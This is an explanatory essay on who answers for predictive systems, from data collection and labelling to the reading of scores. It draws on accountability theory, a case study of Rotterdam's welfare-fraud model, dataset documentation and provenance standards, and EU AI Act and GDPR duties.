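# Human Accountability for the Data Behind Predictive Systems and for the Reading of Their Outputs

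## What it means to answer for a predictive system

A predictive system is software that uses past data to estimate something unknown about a person or a case, usually as a score or a category. Banks use such systems to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, employers to rank candidates, and public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation. A person usually reads the output and then decides. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) mentions an exception, MIDAS, which detected possible benefit fraud and automatically triggered letters to the suspects.

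The same paper traces harm to two sources. The estimate can be wrong, for instance because developers trained the model on unsuitable data. People can also use a sound estimate badly, by failing to discuss it with the person concerned, giving nobody the authority to overrule it, or leaving it to an official who does not know how to interpret it. Often both happen at once. Finding out who is responsible for a bad decision therefore means looking at the people who chose and gathered the data as well as those who read the output and acted on it.

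### The path of one credit application

Suppose a bank refuses someone's loan application. Six steps led to the refusal, and most of them happened before the person applied.

1. Choosing what to predict. Managers and data scientists, at the bank or at a firm that sells it software, turn a business question into something measurable. "Will this person repay?" might become "did past borrowers fall 90 days behind within two years?" That recorded outcome is the label, the thing the model learns to predict. It is also a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly.
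2. Collection. Bank staff, other lenders and credit bureaus (companies that compile people's borrowing histories) supply records of past borrowers and of the new applicant.
3. Processing. Data engineers join these sources, repair or drop incomplete records, and turn what remains into numbers. Collection and processing together make up the data pipeline.
4. Training. Developers pick a type of model, fit many versions of it to the past records and keep the version that does best on a measure of their own choosing.
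5. Output. The bank's staff run the finished model on the new application and obtain a score, which they compare with a cut-off that the bank's risk managers have set.
6. Human decision. A loan officer reads the score, perhaps alongside a short computed explanation, and approves or refuses.

Real projects are less orderly than this. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, describe developers who rework a model until it passes a performance threshold, and another group who monitor it once it is in use. Hauer and colleagues divide the process into eight phases, and different people may be in charge of each. The applicant meets only the loan officer, who probably had no say in the label, the data or the model.

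### An actor, a forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed defining accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, which can be little more than good behaviour, and an observer can check whether it applies. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition isn't limited to them.

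Each condition excludes something that often passes for accountability. A company that publishes a report on its models has addressed the general public, but no particular forum has questioned it. A company that invites comments on a planned system is consulting people, whereas accountability as Bovens defines it concerns past conduct. Scholars have argued most over whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because without one the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, can still be very effective at securing redress.

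Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied this scheme to software. Wieringa gathered 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, selected 93 as the core, and analysed them by Bovens's elements: the actor, the forum, the relation between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. The resulting definition covers obligations to justify a system's design, its use, its decisions and their effects. The main difference from Bovens's ministers and commissioners is the number of parties. The developer and the operator may both be actors, and a regulator, a consumer agency, a campaigning organisation or society at large may each be a forum.

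Applied to the refused loan, the elements come out differently at the two ends of the path.

| Element | At the data end | At the output end |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Those who chose the label and those who supplied and cleaned the records, with the firms that employ them | The bank that relies on the score and the officer who acts on it |
| Forum | A data protection authority, an auditor, a bank that buys the data | The applicant, an ombudsman, a court |
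| Account | Why these records and this label, where the records came from, what the engineers changed | Why this person received this score, and why the bank relied on it |
| Judgement | Whether the data are lawful, accurate and fit for the purpose | Whether the bank had good grounds to refuse |
| Consequences | Correction or deletion of records, retraining, a fine | Reversal of the decision, compensation, a change in lending policy |

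Someone who can answer for the data behind a system may be unable to answer for how its output is read, and vice versa. The loan officer, for instance, may have sound reasons for trusting the score but be unable to say anything about the records behind it. The forums also differ in what they look for, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A data protection authority might find nothing wrong with the records while a court finds the refusal discriminatory. It can also be unclear who is owed the account. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a developer whose training data has gaps that raise the error rate for a whole group owes an explanation to everyone in the group, since they all ran the higher risk, or only to the member the error hurt.

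### Four barriers

In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were ceasing to answer for harm done through computers, and she named four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later reworked these barriers for systems that learn from data.

She called one barrier "many hands". So many people contribute to a system that no single person took the decision that caused the harm. For example, a small firm might download a general-purpose model, such as Google's language model BERT, and adapt it to a narrow task that its makers never tested it for. If the result is biased, the makers may be at fault for failing to state the model's limits, or the firm for failing to check them. Bovens had found the same problem in government offices, where conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned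 decisions". He writes that a forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He considers individual accountability the most morally adequate, but it requires knowing who did what. Holding the organisation to account is easier, since a regulator can fine a bank without finding out which engineer dropped which records.

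"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when people treat errors as an unavoidable part of software for which nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. If it does markedly worse in clinics, the developers can call the drop a bug and so avoid admitting that they tested it carelessly or that the new patients differ from those in the training data. The excuse is more plausible now than it was in 1996, because some error is inherent in statistical prediction. But which errors count as unavoidable changes as testing tools improve, and a developer who does not use the better tools once they exist is negligent.

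Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which caused the injury but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues give the modern example of Northpointe, whose risk-assessment tool the news organisation ProPublica accused of bias in 2016. Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which the tool showed no bias. The incompatibility is real, but it does not make mathematics responsible, because people still had to choose which definition the tool should satisfy and whether to sell it for that use.

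The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which owners have strong property rights over software and data but little responsibility for the damage these cause. Vendors refuse access to independent auditors by claiming that their systems are trade secrets, and they disclaim liability in their terms of service. The authors favour strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm compensates the victim even if nobody has proved fault. Victims would then no longer bear the cost of bad luck. But the responsible party could pay without explaining what happened, so strict liability alone would not make it answer for the harm.

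The paper is conceptual and its cancer detector is hypothetical, so it does not establish how often people escape blame in these ways. It also gives a more hopeful example, in which many researchers traced discriminatory outputs to biased or unbalanced training data and set about correcting for it, when they could have dismissed the outputs as bugs or as a property of the mathematics.

### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

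Proposals for overcoming these barriers usually ask for one of four properties, which people often confuse:

- Transparency is the disclosure of information about how people built a system or how they use it.
- Interpretability belongs to a model simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation.
- Explainability is the possibility of giving an understandable account of an output, often through a post-hoc explanation, one that software computes after training without changing the model.
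- Auditability means that records and access exist which allow an outsider to reconstruct and test what happened.

Hauer and colleagues explain why publishing source code, as a form of transparency, achieves less than people expect. The code consists of two programs, one that learns from data and one that contains the resulting model and applies it to new cases. The settings and the measures of quality and fairness that steer the learning are often not in the code, and with some methods even the order of the training data changes the model. An outsider may learn more by running artificial applications through the system and comparing the results. Hauer and colleagues call this kind of access "inspectability" and regard it as the counterpart of a forum's right to ask questions.

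Suppose the refused applicant's credit file contains a default by another person of the same name. The bank has published a full description of its system and its data sources. The model is a table of points that anybody can add up. The refusal letter correctly gives "previous default" as the main reason. The bank has logged every input, and an auditor could confirm that the model processed the file as its developers intended. The system therefore has all four properties. When the applicant complains, the bank replies that it relied on the credit bureau. The bureau replies that it passes on what lenders report, and the lender that reported the default has closed. If no authority can make any of them justify the record, and none of them loses anything by leaving it there, nobody answers for the refusal. Many countries do give people a right to have such an error corrected. Unlike disclosure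 or a simpler model, that right puts a duty on a particular body and lets someone enforce it.

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that a person can see inside a system without knowing how it works, and can know how it works without being able to govern it. Advocates of transparency tend to assume otherwise. Developers do not always understand their own systems, and descriptions go out of date as the systems change. Knowing how a system works also does not give anyone the power to compel a change. Ananny and Crawford set out ten limits of transparency and propose building accountability around them. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, similarly finds the public debate too preoccupied with the opacity of algorithms, and describes accountability as a social practice made up of actors, forums and shared norms.

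Researchers disagree about how much of the case for openness remains. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, remarks prepared for a round table at the European Parliament, the technology researcher danah boyd (2016) argued that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" because it is technically untenable and distracts from the politics at stake. Bovens takes the milder view that accountability needs transparency but also more, as do Cooper and colleagues. The credit example favours this view, because without the reason in the letter, the applicant would not have known to look for a false default.

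### The ACM's principles of 2017

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scientific society with about 100,000 members, combined several of these demands early on. Its US policy council approved a statement of seven principles in January 2017, and its European committee endorsed them in May. In the press release, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), ACM asked whether the data behind credit scores contain prejudicial information.

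The society sent the full text to the US standards agency NIST as an attachment to ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). The text lists seven principles: awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Under data provenance, builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and explore the biases this may have introduced. Under explanation, institutions should explain both the general procedure and the specific decision. Under auditability, they should record models, data and decisions so that others can examine them when they suspect harm. The accountability principle makes institutions responsible for decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithm reached them, so a bank could not excuse a decision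 by saying that its model is too complicated.

The statement deals well with the first part of Bovens's definition, giving an account, but is weak on the parts that follow. It "encourages" institutions to explain decisions and publish test results. It also calls on regulators to encourage ways of questioning decisions and obtaining redress, but it specifies no forum or penalty. It accepts that privacy, trade secrets and the risk of people gaming the system can justify showing the data only to qualified and authorised individuals, who would rarely include the applicant.

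### Who the law holds responsible

European Union law has names for the actors involved. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines two of them for the AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. A provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's data protection law, adds the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The AI Act also sets special requirements for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes judging people's creditworthiness.

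If the bank bought its scoring system, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the system for itself, it is both, because under the Act its first use of the system counts as putting it into service. A credit bureau that only supplies records is neither. Its duties for those records come mainly from its role as a controller under data protection law.

Most of the duties that come with the high-risk label do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in technical standards and national arrangements. The GDPR already binds the bank and the bureau as controllers.

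## Decisions made when data are collected

A model can find patterns only in what someone has recorded. Before training starts, people decide which outcome to predict, which label to use as a proxy for it, whose records to include and what to write down about each person. The people who write the records are often not thinking of a model, as when a caseworker types a note about a client's clothes while trying to get that client a job.

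The fullest public account of such choices concerns the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which used a model to pick welfare recipients for investigation. *Methodology*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains how the newsroom obtained the model and its code and tested them itself. Of the dozens of cities it approached, only Rotterdam shared both. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but it sent a web page of charts whose source code turned out to contain the records, without names.

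### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. In 2017 the city began using a model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, that gave recipients a risk score between 0 and 1. The city took over the model in 2018. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), up to a third of the people investigated each year were chosen using the model. Officials chose the others at random, from anonymous tips or by theme, such as single men in one neighbourhood.

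Investigators sometimes checked only bank statements and proof of address. In other cases, they visited people at home and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people with high scores have lost their benefits since 2018, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The model also selected Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61, who had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Investigators took more than five months to close her case and found nothing wrong.

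Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the values from many small decision trees, in this case 500. Each tree assigns a person a value based on the answers to up to nine yes-or-no questions, and each new tree is trained to correct the mistakes of those before it. The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated before, with 315 variables for each and a label recording what the investigators had found.

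### The outcome and its label

Rotterdam's label "yes fraud" covered any breach of the rules, intended or not, although fraud ordinarily means deliberate deception. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beantwoording technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN*, the municipality's answers to councillors, distinguishes fraud from errors caused by carelessness or disorderly paperwork, and calls both irregularities. Many breaches occur because recipients must immediately report small changes in income or household, through a procedure that many of them don't understand. A model trained on this label will partly predict who has trouble with forms, so weak Dutch could raise a person's score even if people with weak Dutch never cheated.

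Gemeente Rotterdam has since argued, in *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), that the people the model selected were never under investigation for fraud. It says they had a "re-examination", a periodic conversation with an income adviser that mostly turns up mistakes that need correcting. That is probably a fair description of what the label measured, but it fits badly with the project's name, "analytics uitkeringsfraude", or benefit fraud analytics. Whoever answered for the label would have had to decide beforehand whether the model was meant to find errors or fraud. If the city wanted to find errors, it needed a reason for responding to a high score with an investigation when help with the forms might have done more good. If it wanted to find fraud, it had to separate out the intentional cases and show that there were enough of them to train on.

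A label also reflects the rules in force when it was assigned. Rotterdam has since relaxed its limits on money from friends and family, and it now lets adults live together without affecting their benefits, so some old "yes" labels describe things that are now allowed. In a random sample from the model's period, about 21% of recipients had some irregularity. The city's re-examinations found irregularities in 13.8% of cases in 2022 and 10.6% in 2023. Differences in how the city selected people may explain part of the fall, but anyone who reuses old labels has to show that they still match current law.

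### Who is in the sample

The city had labels only for people it had investigated, and it had chosen many of them because it already suspected something. About half the people in the training data had a "yes" label, compared with 21% in the random sample.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a city has 1,000 men and 1,000 women on welfare, and one in five of each has an irregularity in their benefits. Officials investigate 100 men chosen at random and find 20 irregularities. They investigate 100 women after tips from neighbours, half of which prove right, and find 50. In the resulting data women look two and a half times as risky as men, although the true rate is the same for both. A model trained on these 200 cases would send officials to more women the next year, and few new men would enter the data to correct the error.

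The city needed P(irregularity | traits), the probability that a person with certain recorded traits has an irregularity. From its data, it could estimate only P(irregularity | traits, investigated). The two are equal when, among people with the same recorded traits, the reasons for investigating someone are unrelated to whether that person has an irregularity. Random selection meets this condition, but selection based on tips does not, because a tip is meant to identify someone who has an irregularity. Rotterdam used only the ranking of the scores. If tips and themes had raised the rate equally for everyone, the scores would have been too high but the ranking would have stayed the same. Raising the rate more for some groups than for others can distort the ranking.

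Nobody outside the city can say how large this effect was, because Rotterdam declined to reveal how each person came to be in the data. Lighthouse Reports treats distortion as very likely but doesn't claim to have measured it. To defend its sample, a city would have to keep a record of why it investigated each person, along with the result.

People under 27 made up 6.93% of welfare recipients, so a representative data set the size of Rotterdam's would have included about 880 of them. Rotterdam's had 52. Yet age was by far the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score. The city was ranking young people based on a few dozen cases. The count alone doesn't show whether officials had seldom investigated young people or engineers had later lost their records.

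Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article in the Dutch municipal trade press, suggests that Rotterdam should have used data on all welfare recipients, but people whom nobody has investigated have no label. The practical remedy is to investigate a random sample and train on that. The city later decided to do this for a successor model, as described in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a legally required study of that model's risks. Random selection removes the bias from tips and themes, but not bias in what an investigator counts as an irregularity once the conversation has begun.

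Richardson, Schultz and Crawford described the same problem in policing in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019). They studied 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing tools while under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Police records from such periods document whom officers stopped and arrested, sometimes unlawfully, and omit offences that nobody pursued. In Chicago, the researchers could connect these records directly to the city's predictive system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information about the tools was public for them to assess the risk properly. They relied on legal and other documents, so they could show how bad records might reach a model but couldn't measure the effect on its predictions.

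Deleting a sensitive variable does not correct for how the remaining data were collected. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) describes how the Dutch police tested a crime prediction system that used the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background, then dropped that variable before the national launch in 2017. The system still used past crime reports, which depend on what people choose to report and where officers patrol.

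### What gets recorded, and by whom

Rotterdam's 315 variables included age, district, the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. Around 20 concerned language. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, for example of how well a person could influence others.

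Caseworkers could also add general comments, but the model received only a 1 for a comment or a 0 for an empty field. "Shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention this, or even that their notes went into a risk model. Another variable gave each person's language as a number, and about half the people in the data had a 0. When the journalists asked what 0 meant, the city's director of income said the city didn't know. People with that code were over-represented among the highest scores.

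The person who enters a judgement like these rarely decides whether a model will use it. To justify such an input, a manager would have to show that different caseworkers apply it in the same way, that they know it will go into a model, and that it has some plausible connection with the outcome. Much of the list would have failed the last test. Van Schie and colleagues point out that it included good reasons for missing work, such as physical or psychological problems, but left out how much benefit a person had received and whether they met the conditions for it.

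They also argue that the categories continue a much older suspicion of single and migrant mothers in Dutch welfare policy, and that officials could have noticed this by reading the list before launch. Reading a list takes less work than taking apart a model. But their main evidence is a table of how heavily the model relied on each variable, which doesn't show the direction of the effect. The age at which a woman had her first child scored 11.17 on a scale where age scored 100, but someone would have to run the model to find out whether early motherhood raised or lowered the risk.

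In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) had already named such problems data cascades, which they defined as compounding events in which problems with data cause harm later. They interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, and found that 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% two or more. Typical causes were developers who knew too little about the field, poor incentives for the people collecting data, and weak documentation passed between organisations. The percentages are based on what a selected group of practitioners remembered, so they aren't a rate for the industry. In the Rotterdam investigation, outsiders could trace a case from the caseworker's data entry to the score. The problems with the comment field and language code were both failures of documentation,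 and the model's developers could have found either by asking a caseworker.

### What the reconstruction found

Lighthouse Reports compared groups in two ways, both times counting who had risk scores in the top tenth. The first test compared the real people in the training data, for example parents with everyone else, so a gap might be due to other characteristics that parents share. The second test scored two copies of the data, one with everyone set to "parent" and the other with everyone set to "not a parent". Any gap between the copies comes from the trait itself, or from the bundle of traits that the testers changed.

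| Groups compared | Test | How much likelier the first group was to reach the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and strong Dutch | Altered copies | About 2.2 times |
| Dutch language requirement not met and met | Real people | Almost 2 times |
| Financial difficulties and none | Real people | More than 2 times |
| Mothers with financial difficulties and men with the opposite traits | Altered copies | Almost 3 times |
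| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Altered copies | More than 5 times |

The two tests gave different results for parents. Real parents were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from things that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Changing only gender moved the mean score by less than 0.02, although women were still 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. The effect on one person can differ greatly from the average in a model of this kind, because the answer to one question determines which questions follow. When Ceelie entered her own details into a reconstruction of the system, switching from male to female raised her score from just over 0.4 to 0.51. Her final score was 0.64, which the city classed as high risk.

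None of this shows that the flagged groups broke the rules less often than their scores implied. The city withheld the labels needed to test that, so the journalists couldn't compare error rates between men and women or between migrants and others. They also had to test the model on its own unrepresentative training data. Synthetic data built to resemble it mostly gave similar results. Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

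The model's accuracy is disputed. According to internal documents, it performed 50% better than random selection. If the baseline was the 21% irregularity rate in the random sample, about 32 of every 100 people selected would have had an irregularity. The city also supplied a chart plotting the share of real cases the model caught against the share of blameless people it flagged, at every cut-off. Random selection produces a diagonal line on such a chart, and Rotterdam's curve ran only slightly above it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

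That seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right. Gemeente Rotterdam reports that from 2018 to 2021 the model's selections led to more terminated benefits and repayments than random or themed ones. It adds that the officials who carry out re-examinations don't know how a person was selected, which would make the comparison fairer. But the city weakens its case by claiming that a model trained on random cases is more effective than random selection "by definition". The model still has to find a pattern that holds for new people, and training on a random sample doesn't guarantee that it will.

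### Why the city stopped

The city's independent Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) examined the system in 2021 and reported its findings in *gekleurde technologie*. The auditors could not trace officials' choices on ethical questions, and recipients had no good way to see what part the algorithm played in their selection. Low literacy could act as a proxy that biased the results, and the city had done too little to prevent this. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older methods.

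Rotterdam had already written code to test whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but told the journalists that it never ran it. It did run similar tests, which found such differences. The city changed its selection of variables four times. In 2021 it removed gender and several language variables but kept age, number of children and length of relationship. When bias remained, it suspended the model late that year. Gemeente Rotterdam gives 2021 as the year of last use, although Van Schie and colleagues credit the journalists with ending the system in 2023. In 2023 the city put work on the successor on hold, around the time that the Dutch data protection authority began asking questions.

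### Duties that begin at collection

The GDPR would have required the city to justify many of these choices even if it had never built a model. Under Article 5, a controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation), and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong for that purpose (accuracy). The controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so the body that chose to collect the data must explain that choice. Article 10 of the AI Act adds requirements for the training data of high-risk systems.

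Gemeente Rotterdam applied all three principles to the successor model, with mixed results. The data came from two municipal systems, one for paying benefits and one for helping people back into work. The city reasoned that it had collected both sets to carry out the Participation Act, the Dutch welfare law, and that checking benefits served the same purpose. This reading is generous, because someone who discusses depression with a job adviser would hardly expect the conversation to count towards an investigation, even if a single statute covers both.

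The city accepted that data minimisation allowed it to use only data strictly necessary for its purpose. It removed the day from dates of birth and the letters from postcodes. It also excluded every variable taken from a free-text field, since caseworkers' descriptions of people were often subjective. Yet it started with as many variables as possible, reasoning that more would improve prediction, and left the developers to discard those that made no difference. This reverses the proper order, because a controller that has to show necessity should have a reason for using a variable before finding that it helps.

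The city relied largely on routine checks, in which a second employee reviews the work of the first, to keep the data accurate. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data are used. A second employee can catch a mistyped date of birth, but checking a remark about someone's motivation doesn't make it accurate as evidence of benefit irregularities.

### Whether minimisation hides discrimination

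Critics of data minimisation object that an organisation with no data on ethnicity can't find out whether it is discriminating by ethnicity. The objection is a strong one in Rotterdam, where the welfare systems didn't record origin but language, district and shared housing could all serve as proxies for it. Leaving origin out didn't stop people from being ranked by these proxies, and it made the ranking harder to detect.

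The usual reply is that the principle restricts data to what a purpose requires, and testing for discrimination is a purpose too. Rotterdam's plan for the successor shows how such testing could work. The city would take country of origin, parents' country of birth and former nationality from the population register. Only one data scientist employed by the city would have access to the data, on two occasions fixed in advance, and would destroy it afterwards. The data could never enter the model. The city's lawyers approved the plan, although the assessment cites the GDPR's exception for explicit consent while describing the one for social security law.

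The plan had two stages. Developers would first exclude any variable whose correlation with a protected characteristic reached 0.3, and look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. This filter is weak on its own, because many variables that each correlate only slightly with origin can together reveal it. The old model's 20 or so language variables had a large effect in combination. The second stage partly compensates for this by testing the finished list of scores. If women made up 40% of welfare recipients, they should make up 40% of those selected, and the same standard would apply to origin. In January 2023 the city was still waiting for the register data, and it halted the project that summer.

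## Records of where data came from

Rotterdam couldn't say what its language code 0 meant, although whoever set up the field presumably knew. A dataset record preserves such knowledge after the people who had it leave. For a regulator or court to hold someone to the record, it must also state who made each choice, when and why, specifically enough that an outsider could show if any of it was false. For example, anyone with the file can check the claim that 52 of the 12,707 people are under 27, whereas "The data represent welfare recipients well" commits the city to almost nothing.

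### What a datasheet asks

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the best-known template in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet listing its operating conditions and test results. The table applies their seven groups of questions to Rotterdam's training data.

| Group | What the creators explain | What Rotterdam would have had to state |
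|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom, and who paid | Whether the city wanted to find fraud or any irregularity |
| Composition | What each row stands for, how many there are, what is missing | 12,707 people, of whom 52 were under 27 |
| Collection | How they obtained the data and chose the sample, and whether people knew or consented | How many people came from random selection, tips and themes |
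| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed, and whether they kept the raw data | That engineers had reduced caseworkers' comments to 1 or 0 |
| Uses | What the data suit and what nobody should use them for | That the "yes fraud" label included honest mistakes |
| Distribution | Who else receives the data, and on what terms | What Accenture, which built the model, could do with the records |
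| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how long old versions remain | Which labels became outdated when the city relaxed its rules |

Several of these answers would have embarrassed the city, and having to write them before training might have led officials to change the model. But the template lets creators decide how fully to answer. Gebru and colleagues advised against automating the answers because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices. A datasheet therefore records what its writers believed they had done. If they forgot a step, or a colleague later reran the cleaning with a different setting, a reader could not tell from the datasheet.

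### A worked record in PROV

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a more formal kind of record. It has three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity, such as a cleaning run, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity or an entity.

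Suppose a bank wants to record how it made the table on which it trained its loan model. In slightly simplified notation, the record might look like this:

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasAttributedTo(bureau_extract, credit_bureau)` | The credit bureau supplied an extract of borrowing histories |
| `used(cleaning, bureau_extract)` | The cleaning run read that extract |
| `used(cleaning, loan_book)` | It also read the bank's own list of past loans |
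| `wasGeneratedBy(training_table, cleaning, 2025-03-10)` | It produced the training table on 10 March 2025 |
| `wasDerivedFrom(training_table, bureau_extract)` | The table contains data from the extract |
| `wasAssociatedWith(cleaning, engineer, script_v4)` | A named engineer ran it, following version 4 of a script |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(engineer, bank)` | The engineer was working for the bank |

An auditor who notices that borrowers without a fixed address are missing from the table can trace its history backwards. The table came from the cleaning run, which used version 4 of the script. If that script drops every record with an empty address field, the auditor can ask the bank and the engineer who ran it to justify the rule. If those borrowers were already missing from the extract, the auditor can ask the credit bureau why. The record reduces the problem of many hands to a short list of people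 to question, though it doesn't settle who was at fault.

PROV lets a program be an agent, so if a record attributes the cleaning only to a program, the auditor has nobody to ask. The `actedOnBehalfOf` line is therefore important, but PROV does not require it. PROV also has no standard way to express why the engineer dropped those borrowers or whether the bureau was allowed to share the extract, so the bank would have to add those details itself.

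### Technical steps and legal rights

The `used`, `wasGeneratedBy` and `wasDerivedFrom` lines make up the table's lineage, the technical part of its history. Provenance also covers who created the data, under what authority, and who has held them since. A bank could have complete lineage for a table it has no right to use, if the bureau licensed the extract for checking identities and not for training models. In other cases, a signed contract covers a file that nobody can connect to the table in use.

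Many writers use "provenance" and "lineage" interchangeably, but data practitioners notice the difference. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026), the latter a former co-chair of the W3C group that produced PROV, spoke to practitioners who complained that their versioning tools recorded what had changed but not why. A small change, such as adding a variable from a new source, could bring a different legal basis or retention period, which the tools did not record. The practitioners wanted lineage systems that also record why data is allowed to move.

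The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, has made the largest measurements of how often information about a dataset's usage rights is lost. In 2023 its members audited more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to adapt language models. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. More than half of the licences listed were wrong, and the errors often made the terms look more permissive than the creators had intended.

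Correcting a dataset's licence label isn't enough, because its sources may carry restrictions of their own. In 2024 the group traced nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets back to their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had a restrictive licence, but more than 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. The people who assembled the datasets had attached new terms without passing on those of the sources. In another 2024 study, the group found that website owners had closed off a growing share of commonly used web text to AI crawlers within a single year, so a record of permission should also include its date.

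All of these were public collections for language and media models, so the percentages can't be applied to a bank's loan file. But a bank that buys an extract has the same difficulty, because it sees the bureau's terms but not the terms under which each lender supplied its reports.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on training data, lists eight matters that providers of high-risk systems must address in their practices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act, reproduces the list. It includes design choices, the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. It also includes labelling and cleaning, whether the provider has enough suitable data, possible biases and the measures against them, and any gaps that prevent compliance.

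The remaining item concerns assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and would have required Rotterdam to state what it took "yes fraud" to mean. The clause on bias gives special weight to cases where outputs influence future inputs, such as when a city trains its next model on data about the people its last model selected.

Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and as free of errors and as complete as possible. These requirements are qualified, and the Act sets no numerical thresholds for them. Whether a provider complies therefore depends largely on the strength of its reasons, which makes the written record more important.

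Article 11 requires that record. The provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, keep it up to date, and write it so that authorities can judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include, "where relevant", datasheets on the training data. These must cover the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and how it labelled and cleaned them. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form.

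The annex requires the people responsible to date and sign every test report, but it does not require a signature on the description of the data. Article 17 partly fills this gap by requiring a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, including those for collecting and labelling data. A regulator could use that framework to find the right department, but not necessarily the person who chose the label.

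When a provider uses sensitive data such as ethnicity to test for bias, as Rotterdam planned to do, the provider's records must explain why this was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked. In 2026, lawmakers moved the exception that allows this use from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category, under the same conditions.

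### Who reads the file

For most of the systems discussed here, the provider is the first to examine the file it wrote and, under the Act's internal control procedure, signs a declaration that the system complies. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have approved for this work. The notified body examines the file and, where it needs to, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.

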